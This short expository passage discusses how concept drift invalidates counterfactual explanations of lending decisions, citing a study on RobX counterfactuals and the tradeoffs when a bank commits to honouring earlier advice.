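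Gradual changes in the data can invalidate even counterfactuals that were robust at first. *Counterfactual Explanations Under Concept Drift* (2026) tracked RobX counterfactuals on artificial data streams. When the model was a decision tree that adapts as new data arrive, only 35% of them were still valid at the end of one stream. Updating the counterfactuals as the data changed prevented most of the loss, but an applicant would then have to follow advice that keeps changing.

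A bank could also promise to honour its earlier advice, whatever the new model predicts. Dutta and colleagues point out that the bank would then have to store every counterfactual it has issued. It could also grant a loan to one applicant and refuse another who is almost identical but never received the advice.
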